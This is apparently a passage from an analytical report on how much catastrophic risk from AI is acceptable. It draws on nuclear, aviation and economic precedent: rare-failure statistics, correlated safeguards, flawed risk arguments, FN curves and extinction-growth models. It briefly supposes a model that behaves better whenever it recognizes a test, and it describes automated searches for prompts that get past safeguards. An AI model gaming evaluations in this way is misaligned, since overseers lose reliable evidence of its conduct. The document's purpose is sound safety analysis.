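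The result depends on how often the program has to act. If a system receives one input a day and testers can simulate each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Testing can therefore support quite strong claims about an emergency shutdown system that rarely has to act.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argued that even if engineers built software this reliable, the engineers wouldn't know it until after a great deal of operational use. Better statistics couldn't solve the problem, because what was missing was evidence.

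The aviation industry's software standard set no numerical limit on software errors, because the available methods for estimating their probability didn't "yield results in which confidence can be placed". Developers instead follow prescribed practices for design, checking and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini objected that following good practice doesn't show that a program meets a very low failure rate. Eighteen years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that the industry still had little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices worked.

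The best defense of the aviation approach is its record. Strigini (2025) acknowledges that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe, but also recalls Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus's salespeople had come to state a one-in-a-billion requirement as fact. An organization can achieve a very low failure rate without being able to prove it in advance, but without that proof it shouldn't present the requirement as a measurement.

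Under *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the best failure rate that a plant's operator can claim for a single computer-based safety system is one failure in every 10,000 times the plant needs it to act. Without a robust justification, the operator may claim no better than about 3 in 10. Showing the 1 in 10,000 rate by testing alone, at 99 percent confidence, takes about 46,000 tests without a failure. Testing isn't sufficient, because ONR also expects evidence of excellent development work and a separate examination by people independent of the supplier.

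The cap forces engineers to design the plant so that its safety doesn't depend on one nearly perfect program. An AI regulator could likewise refuse to credit any single safeguard with a failure rate below some fixed level, whatever the developer's own tests showed.

### Why clean AI tests prove less

AI models are easier to test many times than airplanes. A developer can run 3 million prompts, and the rule of three works reasonably well for ordinary mistakes if the prompts are drawn at random from real conversations. For example, 30,000 randomly chosen conversations without a dangerous medical error would put an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the rate of such errors.

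The conditions behind the rule mostly don't hold for deliberate misuse and catastrophes. One reason is that test cases resemble each other. Suppose a company generates 3 million prompts by rewording 1,000 basic requests, and the model's response depends only on the basic request. The company has effectively run 1,000 tests, so the bound is 3 in 1,000 instead of one in a million. If the wording matters somewhat, the bound lies between these figures, and the company has to measure how much the results vary among rewordings of the same request.

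Criminals also search deliberately for prompts that get past the safeguards. If one prompt in a million does, ordinary users will rarely stumble on it, but a criminal whose software tries a million random variations has about a 63 percent chance (1 − e⁻¹) of finding at least one. The criminal can then reuse or sell that prompt, and the safeguards may fail on nearly every later attempt. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that a model's abilities depend on users' prompts and tools. Testers therefore don't know what real misuse will look like or how to sample from it.

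Each release is also a new system, so a million clean tests of the previous model don't count as tests of its successor, which may have learned to do things the old one couldn't. Even small repairs can cause problems, and Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a stage where another fix is as likely to reduce their reliability as to improve it.

Models can sometimes distinguish a test from real use, for example because a scenario is implausibly neat. If a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99.9 percent of 3 million tests, only the other 3,000 are evidence of how it behaves with real users. The upper bound on the rate of harm is then 1 in 1,000 at best, and the testers probably won't know which 3,000 tests the model failed to recognize.

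A person or program also has to decide whether each answer was a failure. Littlewood and Strigini observed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that confidence then depended on whether the testing software and its grading were trustworthy. Grading AI is even harder because language models, as Jackson and colleagues point out, can fail in ways that hide the error. If a grader misses one type of failure entirely, 3 million clean results provide no evidence about it.

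Evidence about the risk of a catastrophe should be counted in years the world has spent with models of a given ability, rather than in conversations. That count grows by only one each year.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest yearly chance that the record can't rule out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |

The approximation 3/n is inaccurate when n is this small, so these figures come from the exact equation. They still overstate what the record shows, because developers replace their models every few months, so the years don't all test the same system. Several years without a disaster are therefore almost no evidence that a developer meets a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per year.

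Evidence about how a company built its system can fill some of the gap. In a common position published by ONR, nuclear regulators from several countries agree that assessors can't rely only on testing the finished code. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on tests shortly before release. They write that aircraft engineers consider a system safe because of decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". This is good advice on building safer systems, but following it doesn't produce a probability, as the aviation industry found with its software standard.

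### Safeguards that fail together

A developer might try to avoid all this testing by multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards. Suppose a company filters prompts, trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, and filters the model's answers, and each safeguard misses 1 percent of dangerous requests. The company can establish each rate with a few thousand tests. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that a dangerous request gets past all three is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

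But the company may have trained all three safeguards on similar examples. Suppose that one dangerous request in 1,000 uses an unusual code that none of them recognizes. All three fail on that request, so the overall failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000. This is a common-cause failure, in which one weakness defeats several safeguards at once. In the table, each safeguard still misses exactly 1 percent of requests on its own, including the coded ones.

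| Number of safeguards | Requests that get through if failures are independent | Requests that get through with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

Testing the safeguards separately would not reveal the problem, and the fourth safeguard adds almost no protection. If the company instead made one of the first three safeguards recognize half of the coded requests, it would cut the overall failure rate roughly in half. The same arithmetic applies to an insurer whose clients all depend on one AI model.

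Software engineers had hoped to get very reliable programs by asking separate teams to write several versions and letting the versions vote on each answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and other researchers confirmed the result. Programmers working separately can make the same mistake, perhaps because they find the same part of a problem difficult.

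Butler and Finelli calculated how much the assumption of independence matters. In their example, three versions of a program each fail once in a million runs, the program runs once a second, and the system fails when at least two versions fail on the same run. The chance of a system failure is about 1 in 100 million per hour if the versions fail independently, but it could be as high as about 1 in 100 per hour if nobody knows how their failures are related.

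Testing for independence doesn't solve the problem, because shared failures are rare too. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, so if the versions were independent, the system would fail about 3 times in 100 million hours. The versions actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times as often. A year of testing would still have about a 92 percent chance of finding no shared failure, and the engineers might take that as proof that the versions were independent.

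The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) warns its inspectors about operators who claim a large reduction in risk by combining several weak computer systems. For a given accident sequence, systems that the operator hasn't built to the standard of a safety system should together get credit for no more than about a tenfold reduction in risk. When different systems protect against the most serious hazards and one uses a computer, ONR also expects at least one of the others to work without a computer.

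An AI developer could likewise look for safeguards that work differently from its filters. A bank that holds large payments for a day can stop a fraud whatever code the criminal used to get past the model's filters. Even then, the developer should look for shared causes of failure, such as an employee who can switch off several safeguards, before multiplying their failure probabilities.

### When the risk argument itself is wrong

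A very low estimate can also be wrong because someone made a mistake in reaching it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report's estimate is really the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

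The report gives only P(X | A), the chance of a catastrophe if its argument is sound. In the worked example, that chance is one in a billion. The argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening.

- Argument sound: 1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000 ≈ 1 in 1 billion.
- Argument flawed: 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1 million.
- Total: just over 1 in 1 million.

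The total is a thousand times higher than the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

The chance of a flaw in a risk assessment is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. They distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. American physicists had expected 4 to 8 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

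The main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk that a collider in New York would create a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance that the argument was flawed. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The analysis had treated the survival of the Earth and stars as evidence of safety, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was under one in a trillion per year. The experts had missed the flaw, though as far as anyone knows it had not hidden a real danger.

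Some physicists have offered even smaller numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. No human argument is reliable enough to support that figure. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that the argument is flawed, combined with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster if it is, would give 10⁻¹⁸, which is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

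The weak point in this reasoning is P(X | not A), the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed, because nobody knows how to estimate it. It may be small, just as a bridge may be unlikely to fall even if the engineer's proof that it will stand contains a mistake. Critics also object that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, so not dropping it seems just as dangerous. People have described plausible mechanisms for AI, such as helping someone build a weapon. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection is irrelevant to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny".

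This also means that the possibility of error matters much more for some AI estimates than for others. The middle column below uses the figures from the worked case. The last column assumes a 10 percent chance that a company's risk model has missed an important route to disaster, and a 1 percent yearly chance of disaster if it has. Those assumptions are invented, but not especially extreme for a technology this new.

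| Company's estimate | With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw | With a 1-in-10 chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 9,900 | About 1 in 920 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | About 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 1,000 |

A company can mostly ignore the chance that its argument is flawed if it estimates a risk of 1 in 100, but not if it claims 1 in a million. Refining the calculation to get 1 in a billion would gain it nothing, and it would do better to commission a second argument that doesn't rely on the first. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But two arguments can share a weakness, especially if the same team writes both. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend that other people repeat the calculations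 and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real.

### Other kinds of evidence

Engineers have long estimated the likelihood of accidents that have never happened, often starting with failure data for individual components. If a valve fails once in 1,000 demands and a separately powered backup fails at the same rate, an engineer can defend a combined figure near one in a million, because physically separate parts usually wear out independently. The method requires known parts with known failure rates, and it doesn't cover design mistakes. An AI developer can use it for parts of the system it can measure, such as how often a filter misses known attacks, but not for the model as a whole.

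Precursor events, such as near misses, can provide evidence much sooner than accidents do. Suppose a company believes that 1 in 100 serious attempts to build a weapon with its model would succeed, and it detects no serious attempts in a year. By the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound is about 3 attempts a year, and therefore about 0.03 successes a year. A year without a catastrophe would, on its own, only bound successes at about 3 a year. The lower bound is reliable only if the 1 in 100 figure is right and the company can notice attempts. Near misses can also seem more ominous than they were, because investigators tend to look for them after a disaster and forget the many that led to nothing. Ord and colleagues also suggest checking whether a risk model correctly predicts smaller, more frequent accidents.

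Prior knowledge can help too. In a common Bayesian calculation, it counts as extra clean tests. Knowledge worth 100,000 tests plus 100,000 real ones gives a bound of 3 in 200,000 on the failure rate. Someone who starts with no knowledge should give a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. If a company claims a failure rate of one in a billion after 3 million clean tests, its prior knowledge has to be worth another 2.997 billion, so 99.9 percent of the support for its claim comes from prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini found that a good record on similar products and a long clean test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

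Some organizations use the upper bound as if it were the true rate. This is a sensible way to decide whether one system meets one limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators similarly use the rule of three to assign frequencies to side effects that never appeared in trials, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. Using the upper bound to compare systems is riskier. A new safeguard with no failures in 300 tests has an upper bound of 1 percent, while an old one with 30 failures in 10,000 tests has a measured rate of 0.3 percent. A manager who compares these two numbers will keep the old safeguard, even though the new one had no failures in its tests.

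*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against this kind of mixing, and adds that combining several upper bounds makes the result even more pessimistic. Wrongly assuming independence as well pushes the result the other way, and then nobody can tell whether the final figure is too high or too low. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and that analysts should report the whole range of uncertainty. A company could be both candid and conservative by publishing the range and using its cautious end to decide on a release.

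Staged release lets a company gather evidence from real use while few people are exposed. If 1,000 users have a month without a serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000 per user per month. At that rate, expanding to 10,000 users could lead to up to 30 failures in the next month, while doubling to 2,000 could lead to about 6. Staged release therefore suits harms that a company can survive, detect and correct, such as bad advice to individual users. It can't establish that a catastrophe is rare, because a single failure at any stage would be too many. Early users may also be unusually trustworthy, so a first month without serious failures is weak evidence of how safe the system would be in the hands of criminals.

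When the available evidence can't show that a system meets a very strict limit, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that the people responsible could set a looser limit at first and defend it openly as a decision about acceptable risk. If an AI developer has evidence to support a claimed risk of 1 in 1,000 per year but not 1 in a million, it should state 1 in 1,000 and ask whether the people exposed would accept it.

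## Catastrophic harms and who may accept them

Two plants can average the same number of deaths a year even if an accident at one might kill a single neighbor and an accident at the other might kill a whole town. Many people would still much rather live near the first. Some regulators share that preference and require large accidents to be disproportionately rare.

### FN curves and the slope of the limit

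A frequency-number (FN) curve plots how often, per year, accidents kill at least N people. The words "at least" matter. If a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10 people and a separate 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 100, its frequency at N = 10 is 1.1 in 1,000, because the larger accident also kills at least 10. A regulator can draw a limit on the same chart:

permitted frequency of N or more deaths = C ÷ N^α

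C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α is the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, calls a slope of 1 risk neutral, because an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer. With a slope of 2, it must be a hundred times rarer. The British criterion for accidents that kill 50 people has a slope of 1 and C = 0.01 when extended to accidents of other sizes. The Dutch limit for industrial plants has a slope of 2 and C = 0.001.

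| Deaths | British line, per year | Dutch line, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The Dutch line is 100 times stricter for 10 deaths and 10,000 times stricter for 1,000. Dutch authorities use it as a reference point. They may approve a plant that exceeds it if they give reasons, and they must justify the risk even when a plant stays within it.

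A steep line puts a very high price on large accidents. *F-N Criterion lines*, by the engineering consultant Niels Peter Høj, starts from a value of 7 million Swiss francs for preventing one death. With a slope of 2, preventing each death in a 1,000-death accident is worth 7 billion francs, so the whole accident counts as a loss of 7 trillion. With a slope of 3, it counts as a loss of 7,000 trillion, at least 70 times the world's yearly economic output.

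Some extra weight is reasonable, because a disaster that kills a tenth of a country's people may also destroy the institutions the survivors need. Høj recommends estimating this indirect damage separately instead of including it in the slope. That is good advice for AI, since a line drawn for factories becomes meaningless when extended to eight billion deaths. The Dutch line would permit human extinction about once in 6 × 10²² years, and no evidence could show that a company had met that limit.

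### Inconsistent verdicts

Evans and Verlander (1997) objected in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that FN limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023) give an example with a limit of 1/N in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*. One system has 0.1 accidents a year that each kill 10 people, and another has 0.01 accidents a year that each kill 100, so both are at the limit. If each is just tolerable, the two together should also be just tolerable under the sum of their limits, 2/N.

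- 10 or more deaths: 0.11 per year against a limit of 0.2, or 55%.
- 100 or more deaths: 0.01 per year against a limit of 0.02, or 50%.

Together, the two systems use only 55 percent of their allowance, so an owner who had them assessed as a pair could let both have about 80 percent more accidents and still pass. If the regulator applied the original 1/N limit to the pair, the pair would fail. The verdict depends on how the regulator groups the systems, even though the danger is the same.

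Whether a system meets an FN limit also depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the line. Høj compares systems under a limit of 0.01/N. A system that just meets the limit, and whose accidents all kill the same number of people, averages 0.01 deaths a year. Another that touches the line at every size from 1 to 1,000 deaths averages 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075. The two are equally tolerable under the test, although the second kills about 7.5 times as many people on average.

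Evans and Verlander preferred to minimize the average harm, which adds up to the same total however the systems are grouped. An FN line is still useful for spotting a rare disaster that an average would hide. But an AI developer could apply the line to each model, each product or the whole company, and would be tempted to choose whichever grouping meets it. The developer should therefore fix the grouping in advance and publish the expected deaths alongside its FN curve.

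### Losses with no ceiling

The expected loss from a danger can be infinite if there is no limit to how bad things can get. If a $1 billion loss has a 1-in-10 chance of happening, and each tenfold larger loss is ten times rarer, then every size of loss adds $100 million to the expected loss. With no largest possible loss, the total is infinite, and any precaution seems worth its price. If each tenfold larger loss were a hundred times rarer, the total would be only about $111 million. Statisticians call a distribution "fat-tailed" if the probability of extreme events falls slowly, as in the first case.

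In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that fat tails are almost unavoidable when people know little about a danger. If outcomes follow a bell curve with a known spread, extreme ones are extremely rare. But people have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it might be much larger than they think. Averaging over the possible spreads produces a curve with fatter tails.

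Weitzman combined this with the standard assumption that one more unit of consumption becomes enormously valuable to people who have almost nothing. As disasters get worse, their probability falls more slowly than the value of that extra unit rises. The expected value of setting something aside for the future is therefore infinite, however much data people have collected. He called this result the dismal theorem.

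One reply is that losses have a ceiling, since people can't lose more than everything. Weitzman included a ceiling and found that the answer then depended on where he put it. In his model, λ is the value of survival, measured in years of consumption, and p is the chance of a catastrophe that ends civilization. Under a common assumption about risk aversion, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove the danger is 1 − 1/(1 + pλ). His example used λ = 1,000 and p = 0.5 percent, and the other rows are calculated with the same formula.

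| Value of survival, in years of consumption | Share of consumption worth giving up to remove a 0.5% chance |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Studies put the value of one person's life at roughly 100. Weitzman thought the value for civilization was presumably much higher, but nobody knows how much higher.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. In his simplified version, the probability of consumption near a very low level c is proportional to cᵏ, and the harm is proportional to c^(1−α), where α measures risk aversion. The expected loss is infinite only if α is at least k + 2, so it is finite when α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, even though the tail is fat.

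Nordhaus also rejected the assumption that near-zero consumption is infinitely bad. That assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10⁻¹,⁰⁰⁰,⁰⁰⁰, and no society behaves that way. He added that policy should respond only to dangers it can change. If nothing could stop the very worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much anyone spends on deflecting the others.

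He suggested a practical test and illustrated it with building codes for earthquakes. Planners first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent yearly chance, then repeat the analysis with a cutoff of 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the safe distance from the fault stays near 100 meters, they can stop. If it keeps growing to 200, 400 and 1,000 meters, the extreme cases dominate and there is no best policy. An AI developer could do the same with its misuse scenarios and see whether its choice of safeguards stops changing.

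Nordhaus found that past collapses in consumption were not extreme enough for Weitzman's dismal theorem to apply. This offers little reassurance about AI, because the outcomes people fear most have never happened. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible catastrophes but considered climate change much more worrying. He was less worried about asteroids because scientists can estimate the probability of a collision from asteroid orbits and past impacts, but there is no such record for AI.

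The monetary value of the lives lost in extinction has an upper limit if only people now alive are counted. At the British value of £2.5 million per death, eight billion deaths count as £20,000 trillion, so removing a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction is worth £20 billion a year. This large but usable figure leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born, and including them could raise it almost without limit.

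### How much extinction risk would growth justify?

If the loss is finite, economists can calculate how large a chance of extinction the benefits of AI would justify. The best-known attempt is Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, each year of using it has a fixed chance of killing everyone, and society chooses when to stop.

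In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. A 1 percent yearly chance of extinction from AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain from growth, so society should continue with AI. A 2 percent chance is equivalent to losing 12 percent, so society should never start. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to their consumption. At a 1 percent yearly risk, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

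How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which Jones calls γ. It measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI growth before stopping | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, well-being in Jones's units is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level, so it has a ceiling of 7. People now have 6 units, twice the consumption would give them 6.5, and infinite consumption would give them only 7. Someone choosing between 6 units for certain and a gamble on 7 should accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of death.

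In Jones's second model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. The model assumes that consumption would grow by 2 percent a year without AI, which makes the gamble less attractive. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls by half, from 1 in 7 (about 14 percent) to about 7 percent. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction in each case.

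| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable extinction risk far more than greater wealth does, except when γ is close to 1. Cutting the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent increases life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Cures for disease offset extinction risk directly, because both change a person's chance of dying.

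With infinite consumption and γ = 2, giving more weight to the future cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because more is at stake. But if AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent. The increase occurs because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster permanently, and the model counts the extra people almost fully. In his simpler example with a constant number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

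These tables are a poor basis for an organization's risk tolerance. Jones describes his yearly risks as "completely made up" and says the models are meant to show which assumptions matter. The models also treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* objected that the paper ignores the true arguments against extinction, and so "massively overvalues" options that risk it.

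The models also omit the option of waiting until AI is safer. In a later presentation, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asked what that safety would be worth. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per person. He ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the risk and how well spending reduces it. The best level of spending averaged 8 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. He counted only the interests of people alive now. Asking how much to spend on reducing the risk is closer to the ALARP approach, and a developer can act on the answer even if nobody agrees on an acceptable chance of extinction.

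### Prohibiting some outcomes

Many people think that no benefit could justify a chance of extinction, and would prohibit such outcomes rather than weigh them against benefits. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, takes a similar position. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said the world should accept "bounded risks", such as some scams and hacks, in exchange for AI's benefits, but not "the really catastrophic risk".

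*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes the thresholds that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend for intolerable risk. The thresholds cover eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. The researchers want thresholds to include safety margins for uncertainty, and they want companies' response plans to include refusing to release a model.

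A prohibition is harder to weaken through bargaining than a cost-benefit calculation, and like HSE's upper limits, it protects people who gain nothing from the activity. But a ban on an outcome still needs a probability below which the activity may continue. Almost any capable model has a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so a literal ban would prohibit almost all of them. Withholding a model could also carry some risk of catastrophe, for example if the model would have helped to stop a pandemic. A literal ban would then forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

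The Berkeley thresholds apply to severe risks "unless adequately mitigated", so someone has to decide how much residual risk is acceptable, which again requires a risk tolerance. That tolerance must also cover all scenarios together, so a company can't ignore scenarios just because each one seems unlikely. Weitzman similarly criticized economists for setting small, uncertain probabilities to zero.

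A ban on capabilities avoids some of these problems, because testers can check whether a model has a capability. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) lists red lines that Western and Chinese scientists proposed in March 2024. Under these, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, or autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. The red lines also cover seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving developers or regulators.

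But the scientists still had to use words such as "serious" and "substantially", and testers still have to decide whether a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has the ability. Companies may also respond to a red line by adding safeguards instead of stopping. The hacking ability of OpenAI's Astra model puts it at least close to the proposed line on cyberattacks.

### Accepting a risk for other people

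Regulators usually allow much less risk when people haven't chosen it. TU Delft describes a Dutch proposal that multiplies a baseline of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year by a factor for how voluntary the activity is. The factor for mountain climbing is 100, which gives a limit of 1 in 100. For living near a factory that brings the resident no benefit, it is 0.01, which gives a limit of 1 in a million. The engineers took these values from accident statistics, assuming that people accept the risks they live with. That assumption is doubtful, because people may put up with a danger only because they can't afford to move away.

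Extinction from AI would fall at the involuntary end of the scale, since no one could avoid it by giving up chatbots. Even the strict limit on individual risk is too loose for it. When everyone dies in the same event, each person's risk equals the probability of the event, so a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would just meet the limit, even though it would average 8,000 deaths a year.

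People have good reasons to disagree about such a risk. In Jones's first model with γ = 2, a 2 percent yearly chance of extinction is too high for an American with average consumption. But it is acceptable for anyone who consumes less than about 86 percent of that average, as most people in the world do, because extra income is worth more to them. A decision made in California could therefore be too cautious for poorer people elsewhere, as well as too reckless.

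A survey by Schuett and colleagues and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, provides the best evidence on what specialists think about who should decide. In the fall of 2024, they invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Who should set thresholds | Average answer |
|---|---|
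| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Of all the statements in the survey, experts most firmly rejected the one that companies alone should have control. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence thresholds (1.54) and that companies might downplay risks to stay within them (1.44). They supported a limit above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) but were evenly split on whether exceeding it should automatically block a release (0.00), mainly because risk estimates are unreliable.

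The survey has some weaknesses. Only 116 people finished it, and almost a third of those who gave a location lived in the United States. The questions assumed that thresholds were worth having. Schuett also co-wrote the earlier paper by Koessler and colleagues, and several of the survey's statements tested that paper's proposals.

Experts favored input from academics (1.43) and from the people most affected (1.04) over input from the general public (0.66). They were neutral on basing limits on the risks people accept in everyday life (−0.02). The OECD also ran an open consultation, but its 45 participants chose to take part, so they aren't a representative sample of the public. One participant wrote of risk-based limits that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability."

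Companies should be consulted about how much risk is acceptable because they know their models best and employ many of the people who could make them safer. Altman adds that severe restrictions would leave people without the power and benefits they should have. But these reasons don't give a company the right to accept a risk of death for people who aren't its customers. Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug makers aren't allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", a complaint that would have force even if catastrophe were unlikely.

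Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting a limit on risk, partly because doing so means weighing harms and benefits for a whole society. A regulator can also hold every developer to the same limit. Amodei has proposed a regulator modeled on the FAA, with the power to block or reverse a release. But regulators depend on developers for much of their information and may be slow to learn what a new model can do.

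Direct public control would come closest to consent. Some of the surveyed experts doubted that the public, including the people most at risk, knows enough about the technology to give useful advice. This is a reasonable objection to having the public estimate the chance that a safeguard fails, but a much weaker one to asking people how large a chance of disaster they would accept, and for what benefit. A government could therefore ask the public what risk it would accept and leave estimating the chance of failure to specialists who don't work for the developer.

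Even then, a national government would be accepting the risk on behalf of other countries. The experts wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonized (1.14), which would give more of the people exposed some say through their own governments, though people not yet born would still have none.

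## How established industries revised their limits after incidents

Organizations usually revise a limit after an incident. They may change their risk tolerance, their estimate of the risk, or the limit's scope, which is the range of harms it covers. Suppose the owner of a chemical plant tolerates a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a fatal leak and estimates the actual chance at 1 in 50,000. A leak then kills a neighbor and poisons a river.

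- New estimate: investigators find a design fault, and the owner now puts the chance at 1 in 5,000. The plant fails a limit that hasn't moved.
- New tolerance: the owner keeps the old estimate but will now accept only 1 in 100,000. The plant fails although nobody thinks it is more dangerous than before.
- New scope: the owner adds a limit on leaks that poison the river, which the old limit ignored.

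After an incident, a facility's owner may revise its estimate of the risk, the amount of risk it tolerates, or the scope of its limit. Neighbors see the same result in each case, because the owner has to add safeguards. Engineers can check a new estimate against the facts, but a new tolerance or scope is partly a decision about what people value. Unless the owner says which of the three changed, nobody can tell whether to argue about the engineering or the values.

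### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

American law required nuclear plants to provide "adequate protection" but didn't define it. Before 1979, regulators approved plants without directly addressing how safe was safe enough, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Staff and advisers had only proposed a figure, a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident per reactor-year.

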